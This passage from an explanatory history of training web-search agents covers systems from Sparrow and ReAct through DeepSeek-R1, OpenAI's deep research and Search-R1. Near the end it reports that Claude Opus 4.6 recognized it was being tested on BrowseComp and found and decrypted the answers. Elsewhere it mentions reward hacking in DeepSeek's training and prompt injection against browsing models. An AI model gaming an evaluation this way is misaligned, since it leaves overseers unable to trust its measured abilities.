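Training on the preference reward model alone made replies more popular but rule-breaking more common. When Sparrow was trained on both reward models, people trying to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. It improved little or not at all on some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters. They also suspected that search contributed, because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a reply that the rules prohibited.

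DeepMind compared Sparrow directly with GopherCite on the 121 ELI5 questions, using GopherCite's rating procedure. GopherCite scored 59% and Sparrow 54%, with margins of error of more than 7 points, although GopherCite chose among 16 answers and Sparrow among four. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. The same version of GopherCite had scored 66.9% on these questions in DeepMind's original evaluation. A drop of almost 8 points between two runs of the same test is a reason to be cautious about small differences between systems.

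Some of the researchers also checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow against outside sources. They judged about 80% of its factual answers true or mostly true. The questioners had not been trying to trick it, and the researchers warned that anyone who tried could easily find false answers.

Sparrow learned when to search and what to search for, but it could use only one fragment of text at a time and could not open a page, scroll or follow a link. Glaese and colleagues expected that overcoming these limits would require models that reason in several steps.

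## 2022 to 2024: Prompted search and training on model-written examples

In October 2022, a month after DeepMind published Sparrow, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could search in several steps without being trained to do so. The researchers, from Princeton and Google, used prompting, which means placing instructions or worked examples before the question so that the model continues the pattern. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, six examples of a search session.

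### Thought, action, observation

The researchers wrote the examples themselves, using questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are designed to require information from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The example begins with a *thought*, a plan to identify the area and then find its elevation. The *action* is a search for "Colorado orogeny", and the *observation* is the start of the Wikipedia article. Looking up "eastern sector" on that page shows that the area is the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name refers to two regions, so the next search is for "High Plains (United States)", which gives an elevation of 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

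On a new question, the model writes a thought and an action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model can search for a title, look up a word on the page, or finish with an answer. A search returns the first five sentences of the article or a list of similar titles. Yao and colleagues made these tools weaker than the best retrieval systems so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

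ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions from $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is everything the model could write. An action from $L$, called a thought, doesn't affect the environment and only extends the text $c_t$ that the model reads before its next step, so $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. WebGPT had to choose its next command without writing any reasoning first, and it could keep a fact only by quoting it. With thoughts, a model can also record what it still needs to find.

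The table shows PaLM's results on HotpotQA and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, in percent.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Written reasoning, no search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Same, most common answer of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the 21 attempts if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
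| Best systems trained for the dataset | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Writing out thoughts improved the model's results with search on both datasets, but on HotpotQA it still did slightly better from memory. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories. Almost half of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. When the model worked without search, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of its failures. They also appeared in 14% of its correct attempts, compared with 6% for ReAct.

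Prompting looked stronger on WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the model must find and buy an item that fits a request. With one worked example, ReAct met every requirement 40.0% of the time. A model trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions did so 29.1% of the time, and 28.7% after further reinforcement learning. Those trained models were much smaller than PaLM, which ReAct used, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size. Expert shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time, and they looked at more products and rewrote their queries more often than the models did.

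*ReAct* reported its largest gains in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance there to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could lower performance. That study concerns a game, but *ReAct*'s HotpotQA examples also came from the same dataset as the test questions. The format still spread, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it the dominant way to prompt models that use tools.

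### Copying a stronger model

When prompted to use ReAct, smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, did worse than with any of the three simpler methods: answering directly, reasoning without search, and searching without reasoning. Yao and colleagues considered it too difficult to have people write out reasoning and actions on a large scale, so they collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in the correct answer and trained the smaller models further on them, a step called fine-tuning. ReAct then became the best of the four methods. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every way of prompting the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every way of prompting the full-sized PaLM.

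Fine-tuning the small models to answer without search helped much less. Yao and colleagues explained that such training teaches a model to memorize facts, some possibly invented, while the trajectories teach it to look facts up.

This is behavior cloning from a model's demonstrations, keeping only those that reached a correct answer. WebGPT's behavior cloning had no such filter. The filter makes training resemble a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, so failed trajectories have no effect. But the researchers collected the trajectories once, from a stronger prompted model, so the small model was never trained on its own searches or their results.

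*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 500 trajectories from GPT-4 and a Google search tool. Fine-tuning raised the exact-match score on HotpotQA from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-4, prompted with ReAct, scored 42.0%. When half of the searches returned random results, GPT-3.5's score fell by 2.0 points with fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 points with prompting. Chen and colleagues thought fine-tuning may have helped here because GPT-4's trajectories included poor search results and ways of recovering from them.

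Five hundred examples were close to the minimum for the Llama models, which couldn't even learn the format from 200. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024), ChatGPT attempted 500 HotpotQA questions and produced 162 successful trajectories. A model fine-tuned on those trajectories did worse than ReAct with six examples in the prompt.

### A signal from ordinary text

Filtering by correct answers requires questions with known answers, but *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only ordinary web text. The researchers, mainly at Meta, prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert calls to tools such as a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine into this text wherever they might help. A program ran the calls, and the researchers kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

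One text describes a war memorial window in a church in Middleton, England, and then mentions Sir Richard Assheton. The model inserted a search for "War memorial Flodden" just before his name. The search returned a passage saying Assheton built the window, which made the name much easier to predict.

The test compares two values of a weighted prediction error:

$$L = -\sum_{t=0}^{4} w_t \log p(x_{t}), \qquad L^{-} - L^{+} \ge \tau$$

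Here $x_0$ to $x_4$ are the five tokens after the call, and the weights $w_t$ fall from 1/3 on the first to 1/15 on the fifth. $L^{+}$ is the model's error when it is given the call and its result. $L^{-}$ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. With a threshold $\tau$ of 1, the result must make the next few tokens about 2.7 times as likely on average. At that setting, 60,974 texts with Wikipedia searches met the threshold. REALM had used the same idea in 2020, when it trained its retriever to favor documents that helped predict hidden words, but Toolformer could apply it to any tool that takes and returns text.

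The filter measures how much a search helps prediction, which is not quite the same as how useful the search is. One search, prompted by the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!", scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a 1971 hit single.

After fine-tuning GPT-J on the texts that passed, Schick and colleagues tested it on questions, counting an answer as correct if it appeared in the model's first 20 words. The score rose from 18.5% to 26.3% on Web Questions, another set of real Google queries, and from 12.8% to 17.7% on Natural Questions. GPT-3, with about 25 times as many parameters and no tools, scored 29.0% and 22.6%. The trained model called a tool on only 8.5% of the Web Questions until the researchers let a call begin whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens.

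The model could make only one call per question. Because the training calls were generated independently, the training data contained no examples in which one search led to another. Schick and colleagues wrote that the model probably trailed GPT-3 partly because it could not rewrite a query or browse the results.

### Replacing WebGPT's contractors

*WebGLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University, was an attempt to match WebGPT without hiring people to browse, write answers or compare them. The 10-billion-parameter system sends the user's question to Google unchanged, as GopherCite did, and a small network then picks five paragraphs from the resulting pages. The researchers trained this network on paragraphs that a version of GPT-3 had chosen to cite. In a check on 200 questions, 90.2% of GPT-3's choices were relevant, compared with 68.6% of the small network's picks before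 this training.

The same GPT-3 model wrote 83,000 training answers with citations. It sometimes cited the wrong paragraph, so a program corrected the citations by matching the wording of each answer to the sources. The program then discarded answers that had too little in common with their sources, which left 45,000. Instead of paying people to compare answers, Liu and colleagues used likes from question-and-answer forums. They built 249,000 pairs of answers and shortened the long ones because the reward model had learned to favor length. They used the trained reward model to select the best of several generated answers (best-of-n).

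Raters then ranked answers to 200 questions from OpenAI's WebGPT demonstration page. The table gives the share of comparisons that each system won against a human-written answer, and a separate 0-to-3 rating of how relevant its sources were.

| System | Wins against human answers | Relevance of sources |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | 45% | 2.51 |
| WebGLM, 10 billion | 43% | 1.98 |
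| Perplexity, a commercial search assistant | 21% | 1.65 |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 18% | 1.78 |

WebGLM's answers did nearly as well as those of the largest WebGPT, but its sources were clearly worse. Unsupported claims had counted most heavily in WebGPT's own comparisons, but the WebGLM researchers removed the citation marks before the ranking, so raters could not easily take support into account. WebGLM shows that model-written answers and forum votes can replace much of the human data for writing answers. It avoided the problem of learning to search, which made it faster. Its retrieval took about 5 seconds on average, while the researchers estimated that the 13-billion-parameter WebGPT took about 31 seconds per response.

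Another Tsinghua group still collected its examples from people. For *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) built a browser much like WebGPT's and had 23 people use it to answer questions in Chinese. They recorded 5,500 sessions with 125,954 actions. Each question took about 23 actions on average, including 2.5 queries and 3.3 opened pages. Inspectors rejected a quarter of the sessions for faults such as irrelevant facts.

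In WebCPM, Qin and colleagues also kept every scroll as a separate command. OpenAI had merged consecutive scrolls in WebGPT's data, so the model did not see what the person had looked at in between. A person scrolls again because the last screen held nothing useful, so a model that isn't shown that screen has to copy the decision to scroll without seeing the reason for it.

The group fine-tuned 10-billion-parameter models to choose actions, write queries and extract passages, and another model to write the answer. The model chose the same action as the annotator about 60% of the time, though some of the mismatches were probably reasonable alternatives. To measure how much the search helped, the group gave the answer-writing model facts from three sources. Raters judged its answers at least as good as the human ones in 25.5% of cases when the facts came from sending the original question to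 Bing, 32.5% when they came from the trained search model, and 45.5% when people had collected them. Imitating human searchers therefore closed about a third of the gap between a single search and a human searcher in these ratings.

### Learning from its own trajectories

A model can also supply its own training examples. In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues at Google (2023) started with a large prompted model that answered 2,000 questions in the ReAct style. A second prompted model ranked possible steps, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on the resulting trajectories. The improved agent then produced the data for another round. The researchers used no reference answers in training and relied on a model's judgments because human data on multi-step tasks is expensive and difficult to collect.

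They tested the agent on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions written so that typing them into Google doesn't give the answer. After two rounds, the large model improved from 70.3% to 76.1%, a gain of about seven questions. The smallest model, with roughly a hundredth of the parameters, reached 65.9%. Most of the large model's ability could therefore be transferred to a far smaller one without human-labeled trajectories.

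Unlike copying, ranking compares one possible step with another. But the judge was also a prompted model, and if it ranked a plausible query above an effective one, both rounds of training would reinforce that error. *Search-E1* (2026) again trains an agent on its own trajectories, but alternates this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

### Search reaches the public

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and confirmed the following month that it ran on GPT-4. Microsoft said its Prometheus system generated search queries and passed the results to the model. OpenAI announced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT in March and named WebGPT and GopherCite among its inspirations. OpenAI withdrew browsing in July because the tool could reproduce the full text of a page on request, and restored it in September.

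Neither company published an account of how it had trained these products to search. OpenAI left GPT-4's training data and methods out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. In June 2023 the company said it had fine-tuned models to recognize when to call an outside function, but it did not describe the training examples. When it launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, OpenAI said the product used a version of GPT-4o trained partly on synthetic data, including outputs from o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

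### Why few groups repeated WebGPT's recipe

WebGPT combined human browsing sessions, human comparisons and optimization against a reward model, but few published systems did all three in the years that followed. Yao and colleagues, Schick and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all cited the expense of human data as a reason to try something else. That expense was a serious obstacle for a university, but a large company could easily afford WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons, which took about 5,150 hours, or between two and three years of one person's full-time work. WebCPM, an academic project, collected nearly as many browsing sessions as OpenAI had, but still left reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

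Convenience probably mattered more. Chen and colleagues observed that most language agents used prompting because it was convenient and flexible. A researcher could write six examples in an afternoon and reuse them when a better model came out, whereas fine-tuning had to be repeated for each new model. Most researchers outside the companies that built the strongest models also had no access to those models' parameters. And WebGPT's results gave them little reason to attempt reinforcement learning, the hardest stage, since it had added almost nothing to best-of-n.

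OpenAI had not released WebGPT's browser, recorded sessions or trained models, and Qin and colleagues complained that this made the work hard for others to build on. Companies may also have used the same method privately, so the published record shows only that it was rare in open research.

### What the examples left out

A filter based on correct answers would keep the trajectory about Britney Spears's birthplace, including its unnecessary third search. The example doesn't show that two searches were enough, or that a different first query would have worked better. A model trained on the failed attempts might have learned which queries to avoid, but the filter discards them. The filter also biases the training set toward easy questions, since a question the stronger model never answers correctly contributes no examples.

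Prompting has a different weakness. Chen and colleagues pointed out that existing models had not been developed to act as agents, and a few examples in a prompt could only partly make up for this. In their HotpotQA tests, even GPT-4 scored lower when it searched using ReAct (42.0%) than when it reasoned from memory (45.0%). Their search tool returned only one short piece of text per query, which may have held GPT-4 back, but a better tool would not have taught it which queries to send. Yao and colleagues had suggested more human-written trajectories and reinforcement learning as remedies in 2022.

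## 2024 to early 2025: Reasoning models and OpenAI's deep research

Reinforcement learning eventually became the main way to train search agents, but researchers first made it work on problems that required no searching. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1. Both companies had rewarded their models for correct answers in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

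In a talk on OpenAI's forum (OpenAI, 2025), the researcher Isa Fulford said that a model trained this way learns to correct its errors, try several strategies and divide a problem into smaller steps without being shown how. OpenAI published few details of the method, but DeepSeek published many.

### Rewards that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and no demonstrations of reasoning. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

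$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For a math problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. A match earned 1 and anything else earned 0. For a programming problem, the program ran the model's code on a set of test cases. The format reward only required the model to keep its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

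At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and the baseline was the average reward for a problem's 16 attempts. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Human raters couldn't judge that many, which is why WebGPT needed a reward model, but a program with a reference answer can grade them all directly.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also became much longer, and it wrote "wait" more often as it went back over earlier steps.

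DeepSeek's researchers left out demonstrations because they suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. They also noted that written solutions often omit reflection and checking. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model's reasoning more readable, the researchers first trained it on thousands of tidier examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training.

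The method also needed a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's first experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME problems and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Larger models improved substantially, as did a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in mathematics. This requirement probably helps explain why the method did not succeed earlier. Smaller models still did better by copying a stronger one. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME after supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

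### The case against learned reward models

DeepSeek's researchers did not use a reward model on reasoning problems because they had seen over-optimization, which they call reward hacking, during large-scale training. Their other reason was that retraining the reward model to counter it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They did use reward models for requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, and observed the problem there. In the training run they show, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. One run is much weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it supports the same conclusion.

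*DeepSeek-R1* also gives three objections to step-level rewards. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. And if a model does the judging, the policy can exploit that model too. DeepSeek's researchers found that a step-level judge was good at choosing among finished responses, but its benefits during reinforcement learning were small for the computation it required. They cautioned that their failure did not rule the approach out. The first objection is weaker for a search agent, since each query is a separate action. The second is at least as strong, because a query may prove useful only several steps later.

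DeepSeek did consider a language model reliable enough to help with grading when it compared an answer with a reference. This works best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence. Such a grader could recognize that "Weezer" and "The Blue Album" are the same record, which exact match cannot do. It has less room for error than a reward model because it only has to check whether two short answers agree.

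### Search by prompting alone

DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine, and training it to reason improved its mathematics much more than its knowledge of facts. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, about twice the 39.2% of DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same pretrained network but did not have this training. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. DeepSeek's researchers thought a training environment with tools would not be hard to build, and they expected to build one for the next version.

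The same month, in *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model a search engine without further training. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On graduate-level science questions, the model wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per response on average, which they took as a sign that it was missing knowledge.

The prompt tells the model that it can write a search query between two markers in the middle of its reasoning. When it does, a program pauses the model and sends the query to Bing. In one example, the model has to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step chemical reaction and searches for the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde, one of the compounds involved.

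Li and colleagues found that pasting long web pages into the reasoning could disrupt it. They also thought specialized training had left reasoning models less able to read long documents. In their system, the same model therefore reads the pages in a separate step, along with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short extract of what is relevant. The program inserts only this extract into the reasoning, and the model continues from there.

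The table compares this system with simpler ones, including some that use Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MuSiQue contains questions that combine two to four facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers, scored by exact match except on GPQA.

| Method | GPQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
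| Ordinary model, no search | 45.5 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary model, searching when it chooses | 47.0 | 44.6 | 13.0 | 54.4 |
| Reasoning model, no search | 58.1 | 25.4 | 9.0 | 38.4 |
| Reasoning model, one search for the original question | 58.6 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning model, searching when it chooses | 61.6 | 43.0 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
| Search-o1, with extracts | 63.6 | 45.2 | 16.6 | 56.0 |

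Search-o1 had the best score in every column, although its lead on GPQA was small. It answered about 11 more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly than the reasoning model did without search, and the extracts accounted for about four of those. On programming problems, it did no better than the model without search.

When both models could search freely, the reasoning model did no better than the ordinary one on multi-hop questions. Each answered about 42% correctly, averaged over the three multi-hop sets in the table and a fourth, 2WikiMultihopQA. Learning to solve math problems had evidently not taught the model to search better, and its training had never rewarded it for choosing a good query.

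### How OpenAI trained deep research

OpenAI had already begun to train a reasoning model on search itself. It launched deep research in ChatGPT on February 2, 2025. A user asks for a report, and the system spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading before it returns one with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, on tasks that required a browser and Python. The underlying model was an early version of o3, a successor to o1.

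Fulford explained the reasoning behind the project in the forum talk. About a year earlier, OpenAI was having great success with reinforcement learning on math, science and coding problems. The team wondered whether the same methods would work on tasks more people do in their daily work, many of which involve browsing and combining information. They did not want to rely on math skills carrying over to these tasks.

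The model uses a browser much like WebGPT's, can run Python code to process what it finds, and reasons between actions. OpenAI summarized one attempt in which the model had to find the 2012 conference papers in the journal *Scientific Reports* and identify the compound studied in the one that did not mention plasmons. The model found a paper on plasmonic crystals, had trouble loading a page on the journal's site, and looked for a stored copy. It then identified four conference papers and tried to trace them through the meeting where researchers had presented them. A fixed procedure would have needed a rule for each of these situations.

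OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the launch, reports that the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning on new browsing datasets that the company created. Some tasks had a reference answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric. A model that reasoned before giving its verdict graded the responses to both kinds. The reward therefore covered written reports as well as short answers, although people often describe deep research as having learned only from questions with known answers.

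In the forum talk, another researcher, Edward Sun, showed one of the simpler training questions. The task was to find a paper that appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. The clues were that its first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. Sun suggested that a model could download the list of papers, extract the authors' names and then look up where each author worked at the time.

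The system card, the launch post and the team's talks do not give the number of training tasks, the share that had rubrics, the criteria in those rubrics or how the grader's verdicts became a reward. They also do not disclose whether the model first imitated recordings of people browsing, as WebGPT had, or whether training penalized long searches. Fulford said the team tried to make sure during training that citations were correct, but did not explain how. OpenAI published no experiment comparing training only on tasks with reference answers to training that also included tasks with rubrics.

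At launch, deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. But deep research could browse and run code during the test and o1 could not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, gives a more informative comparison because competing systems also had tools. Deep research averaged 67.4% on GAIA with one attempt per question, compared with the previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI blocked several websites during the GAIA test because they contained the answers. On OpenAI's own set of expert tasks, the model did better when it could make more tool calls, including searches.

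A model that reads the open web can also encounter instructions planted on a page to mislead it, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI added training data to make the model ignore such instructions. In its tests, planted text changed the behavior of an earlier version in 1.5% to 4% of cases, depending on the attack, and that of the final version in about 0.5% or less. OpenAI also prevented the model from opening web addresses it had composed itself, because an attacker could get it to put a user's private information in one.

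### The team's case for end-to-end training

Later that month, Fulford and her colleague Josh Tobin explained their approach in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously built agents at a startup in what he considered the usual way, where a person designs a sequence of operations and a language model makes decisions at certain points. He found that this produced a prototype quickly but soon failed in real use, because the designer could not anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions, because they had been trained only on tasks that resembled these decisions.

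Training end to end means letting the model control the whole process and rewarding it for the final result. Fulford argued that no one could write a program as flexible as a model that has learned to change its strategy based on what it finds. Tobin argued more broadly that "you get what you optimize for", so developers should optimize directly for the outcome they want. Both still recommended a hand-built sequence of steps for predictable work, and Tobin preferred ordinary code for firm rules, such as keeping a model out of a particular database.

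Fulford and Tobin were describing their own product and had no controlled comparison. A fair test would compare the trained agent with the same version of o3 in a well-designed workflow. Fulford acknowledged that much of deep research's analytical ability came from o3 itself, and Tobin thought the quality of the training data was one of the less obvious reasons for its success. Their argument is still persuasive because it fits the weaknesses of prompted agents in *ReAct* and *Search-o1*.

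Tobin also said that researchers in 2015 and 2016 had been trying to put the cherries on a cake they had not yet baked, meaning that they were applying reinforcement learning before they had large pretrained models. DeepSeek's failures with small models support this explanation of the timing. The type of reward may also have mattered, though neither company says so. WebGPT already had a capable pretrained model, but its policy may have exploited the reward model. Checking against a reference answer greatly reduces that risk.

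### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for testing search agents. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote them. A writer started from a fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. The writer then ran up to five simple searches to make sure none revealed the answer directly. If another person could find the answer within 10 minutes, the writer made the question harder. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the writers also confirmed that existing models, including an early version of deep research, failed to answer the questions.

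Sun's question about the EMNLP paper has the same structure. Suppose the conference published 5,000 papers in those years. A model that starts from the question may have to go through hundreds of them and look up their authors. Someone who has the right paper only needs to check four authors, and a grader with the reference answer only needs to compare two titles.

Questions like this suit outcome rewards because they are easy to grade and leave the model little room to exploit grading errors. Lucky guesses are also rare, since a random choice would be right once in 5,000 attempts, compared with one in four on a typical multiple-choice question. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the search worked, unless the model remembers the paper from pretraining.

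The questions can also be too hard to learn from. If a model finds the answer in 1% of its attempts, there is about a 15% chance that 16 attempts will include a success, and without one the model learns nothing from the question. At a success rate of 20%, the chance rises to 97%. Questions written backwards from a fact may also have a second correct answer, which the grader would mark as wrong, because the writer cannot search the whole web to rule one out.

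Deep research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 reached 68.9%. Since at least some of deep research's training questions resembled those in BrowseComp, its score partly reflects practice on this type of problem. People in a study for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

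By 2026, the best models were answering about nine out of ten questions. In October, the benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2% and the newer GPT-6 Astra second. Sol's score probably comes from several agents working together, because another tracker, LLM Reference, gives it 90.4% as a single agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%, while OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% in its own tests with its best combination of search provider and number of searches. Ornith-1.5-397B, which DeepReinforce developed and published in November, scored 86.6%.

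Some of this progress may not come from better searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to the questions have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was taking the test, located the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Models may also know some of the facts already and use the web only to confirm them. *LiveBrowseComp* provides 335 new questions designed to remove this advantage. People found them about as hard as the original questions, solving 31%, so a model's lower score on the new questions than on the originals would suggest that it had relied on prior knowledge.

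### What a short answer leaves out

Many requests to a research assistant have no single answer. One of OpenAI's examples for deep research asks for phone adoption, interest in learning languages and changes in mobile use across 20 countries, with advice on where to launch a translation app. A response could be accurate about ten countries and omit the other ten, and a report on a disputed medical treatment could cite only the favorable trials. A model rewarded only for correct short answers gets no practice in judging whether a report is complete or balanced.

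Rewards for correct answers also do little to train a model to choose good sources. A model that finds the right paper on an unreliable website earns the same reward as one that finds it in the conference proceedings. At launch, OpenAI warned that deep research could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumors and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. OpenAI did not say whether the reward contributed to these problems.

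A rubric for open-ended tasks can include completeness, balance and source quality, but the grader then has to use judgment, and the policy may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers considered large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an unsolved problem. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used human annotation to create supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. OpenAI trained deep research partly on open-ended tasks but has not explained how it kept the model from exploiting the grader.

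## 2025: Search-R1 and rewards for correct answers

In March 2025, a month after OpenAI launched deep research, three groups published the search agents Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch. The groups had trained them from open models by rewarding correct final answers. Unlike OpenAI, they described their rewards, data and algorithms in detail.

Jin and colleagues argue in Search-R1 that a model which only follows a prompt has never learned to use a search engine well, and that supervised training needs many high-quality annotated trajectories, which are hard to obtain at scale. They rewarded correct final answers instead, since DeepSeek-R1 had suggested that such a reward might be enough. They also did without a learned reward model, for much the same reasons as DeepSeek.

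### How one attempt runs

Search-R1 prompts the model with a short template. The model must reason whenever it receives new information, put any search query between one pair of markers, and put the final answer between another. Jin and colleagues left out any instruction to break the question into parts, check the work or search at all, so that they could observe what the model learned from the reward.

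A program then runs this loop:

1. The model writes until it completes a query, completes an answer or ends its text.
2. If it has written a query, the program pauses it, retrieves three passages and pastes them into the text between markers. The model continues with everything so far in view.
3. If it has written an answer, the attempt ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again.

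Each pass through the loop counts as one action, and the limit is four. In the attempt at the perfume question, the model used three actions to search and the fourth to answer. If it had searched again, it would have had no action left for the answer.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on how many searches the model made, which passages it found or whether it used the markers correctly.

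### Leaving retrieved text out of the training

The text of an attempt mixes the model's words with passages from Wikipedia. The policy gradient formula leaves out the environment's responses, which here are those passages. But a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write, so a training program that treats the whole attempt as the model's output will adjust the probabilities of the passages too. After a success, it would make the model more likely to write Wikipedia's article on McComb, and after a failure, less likely.

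Jin and colleagues prevent this with a mask that sets every retrieved token's contribution to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% on average with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with it and 26.2% without. R1-Searcher and ReSearch use the same kind of mask.

### PPO and clipping

Jin and colleagues trained most of their models with PPO, the method OpenAI had used for WebGPT. In simplified form, it maximizes

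$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} I_t \,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is all the text before it. The mask $I_t$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, so $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since the attempt. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the attempt was than expected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts.

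The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Search-R1 uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 brings no further improvement. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that clipping removes the incentive for excessively large updates. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the incentive to reverse a change in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

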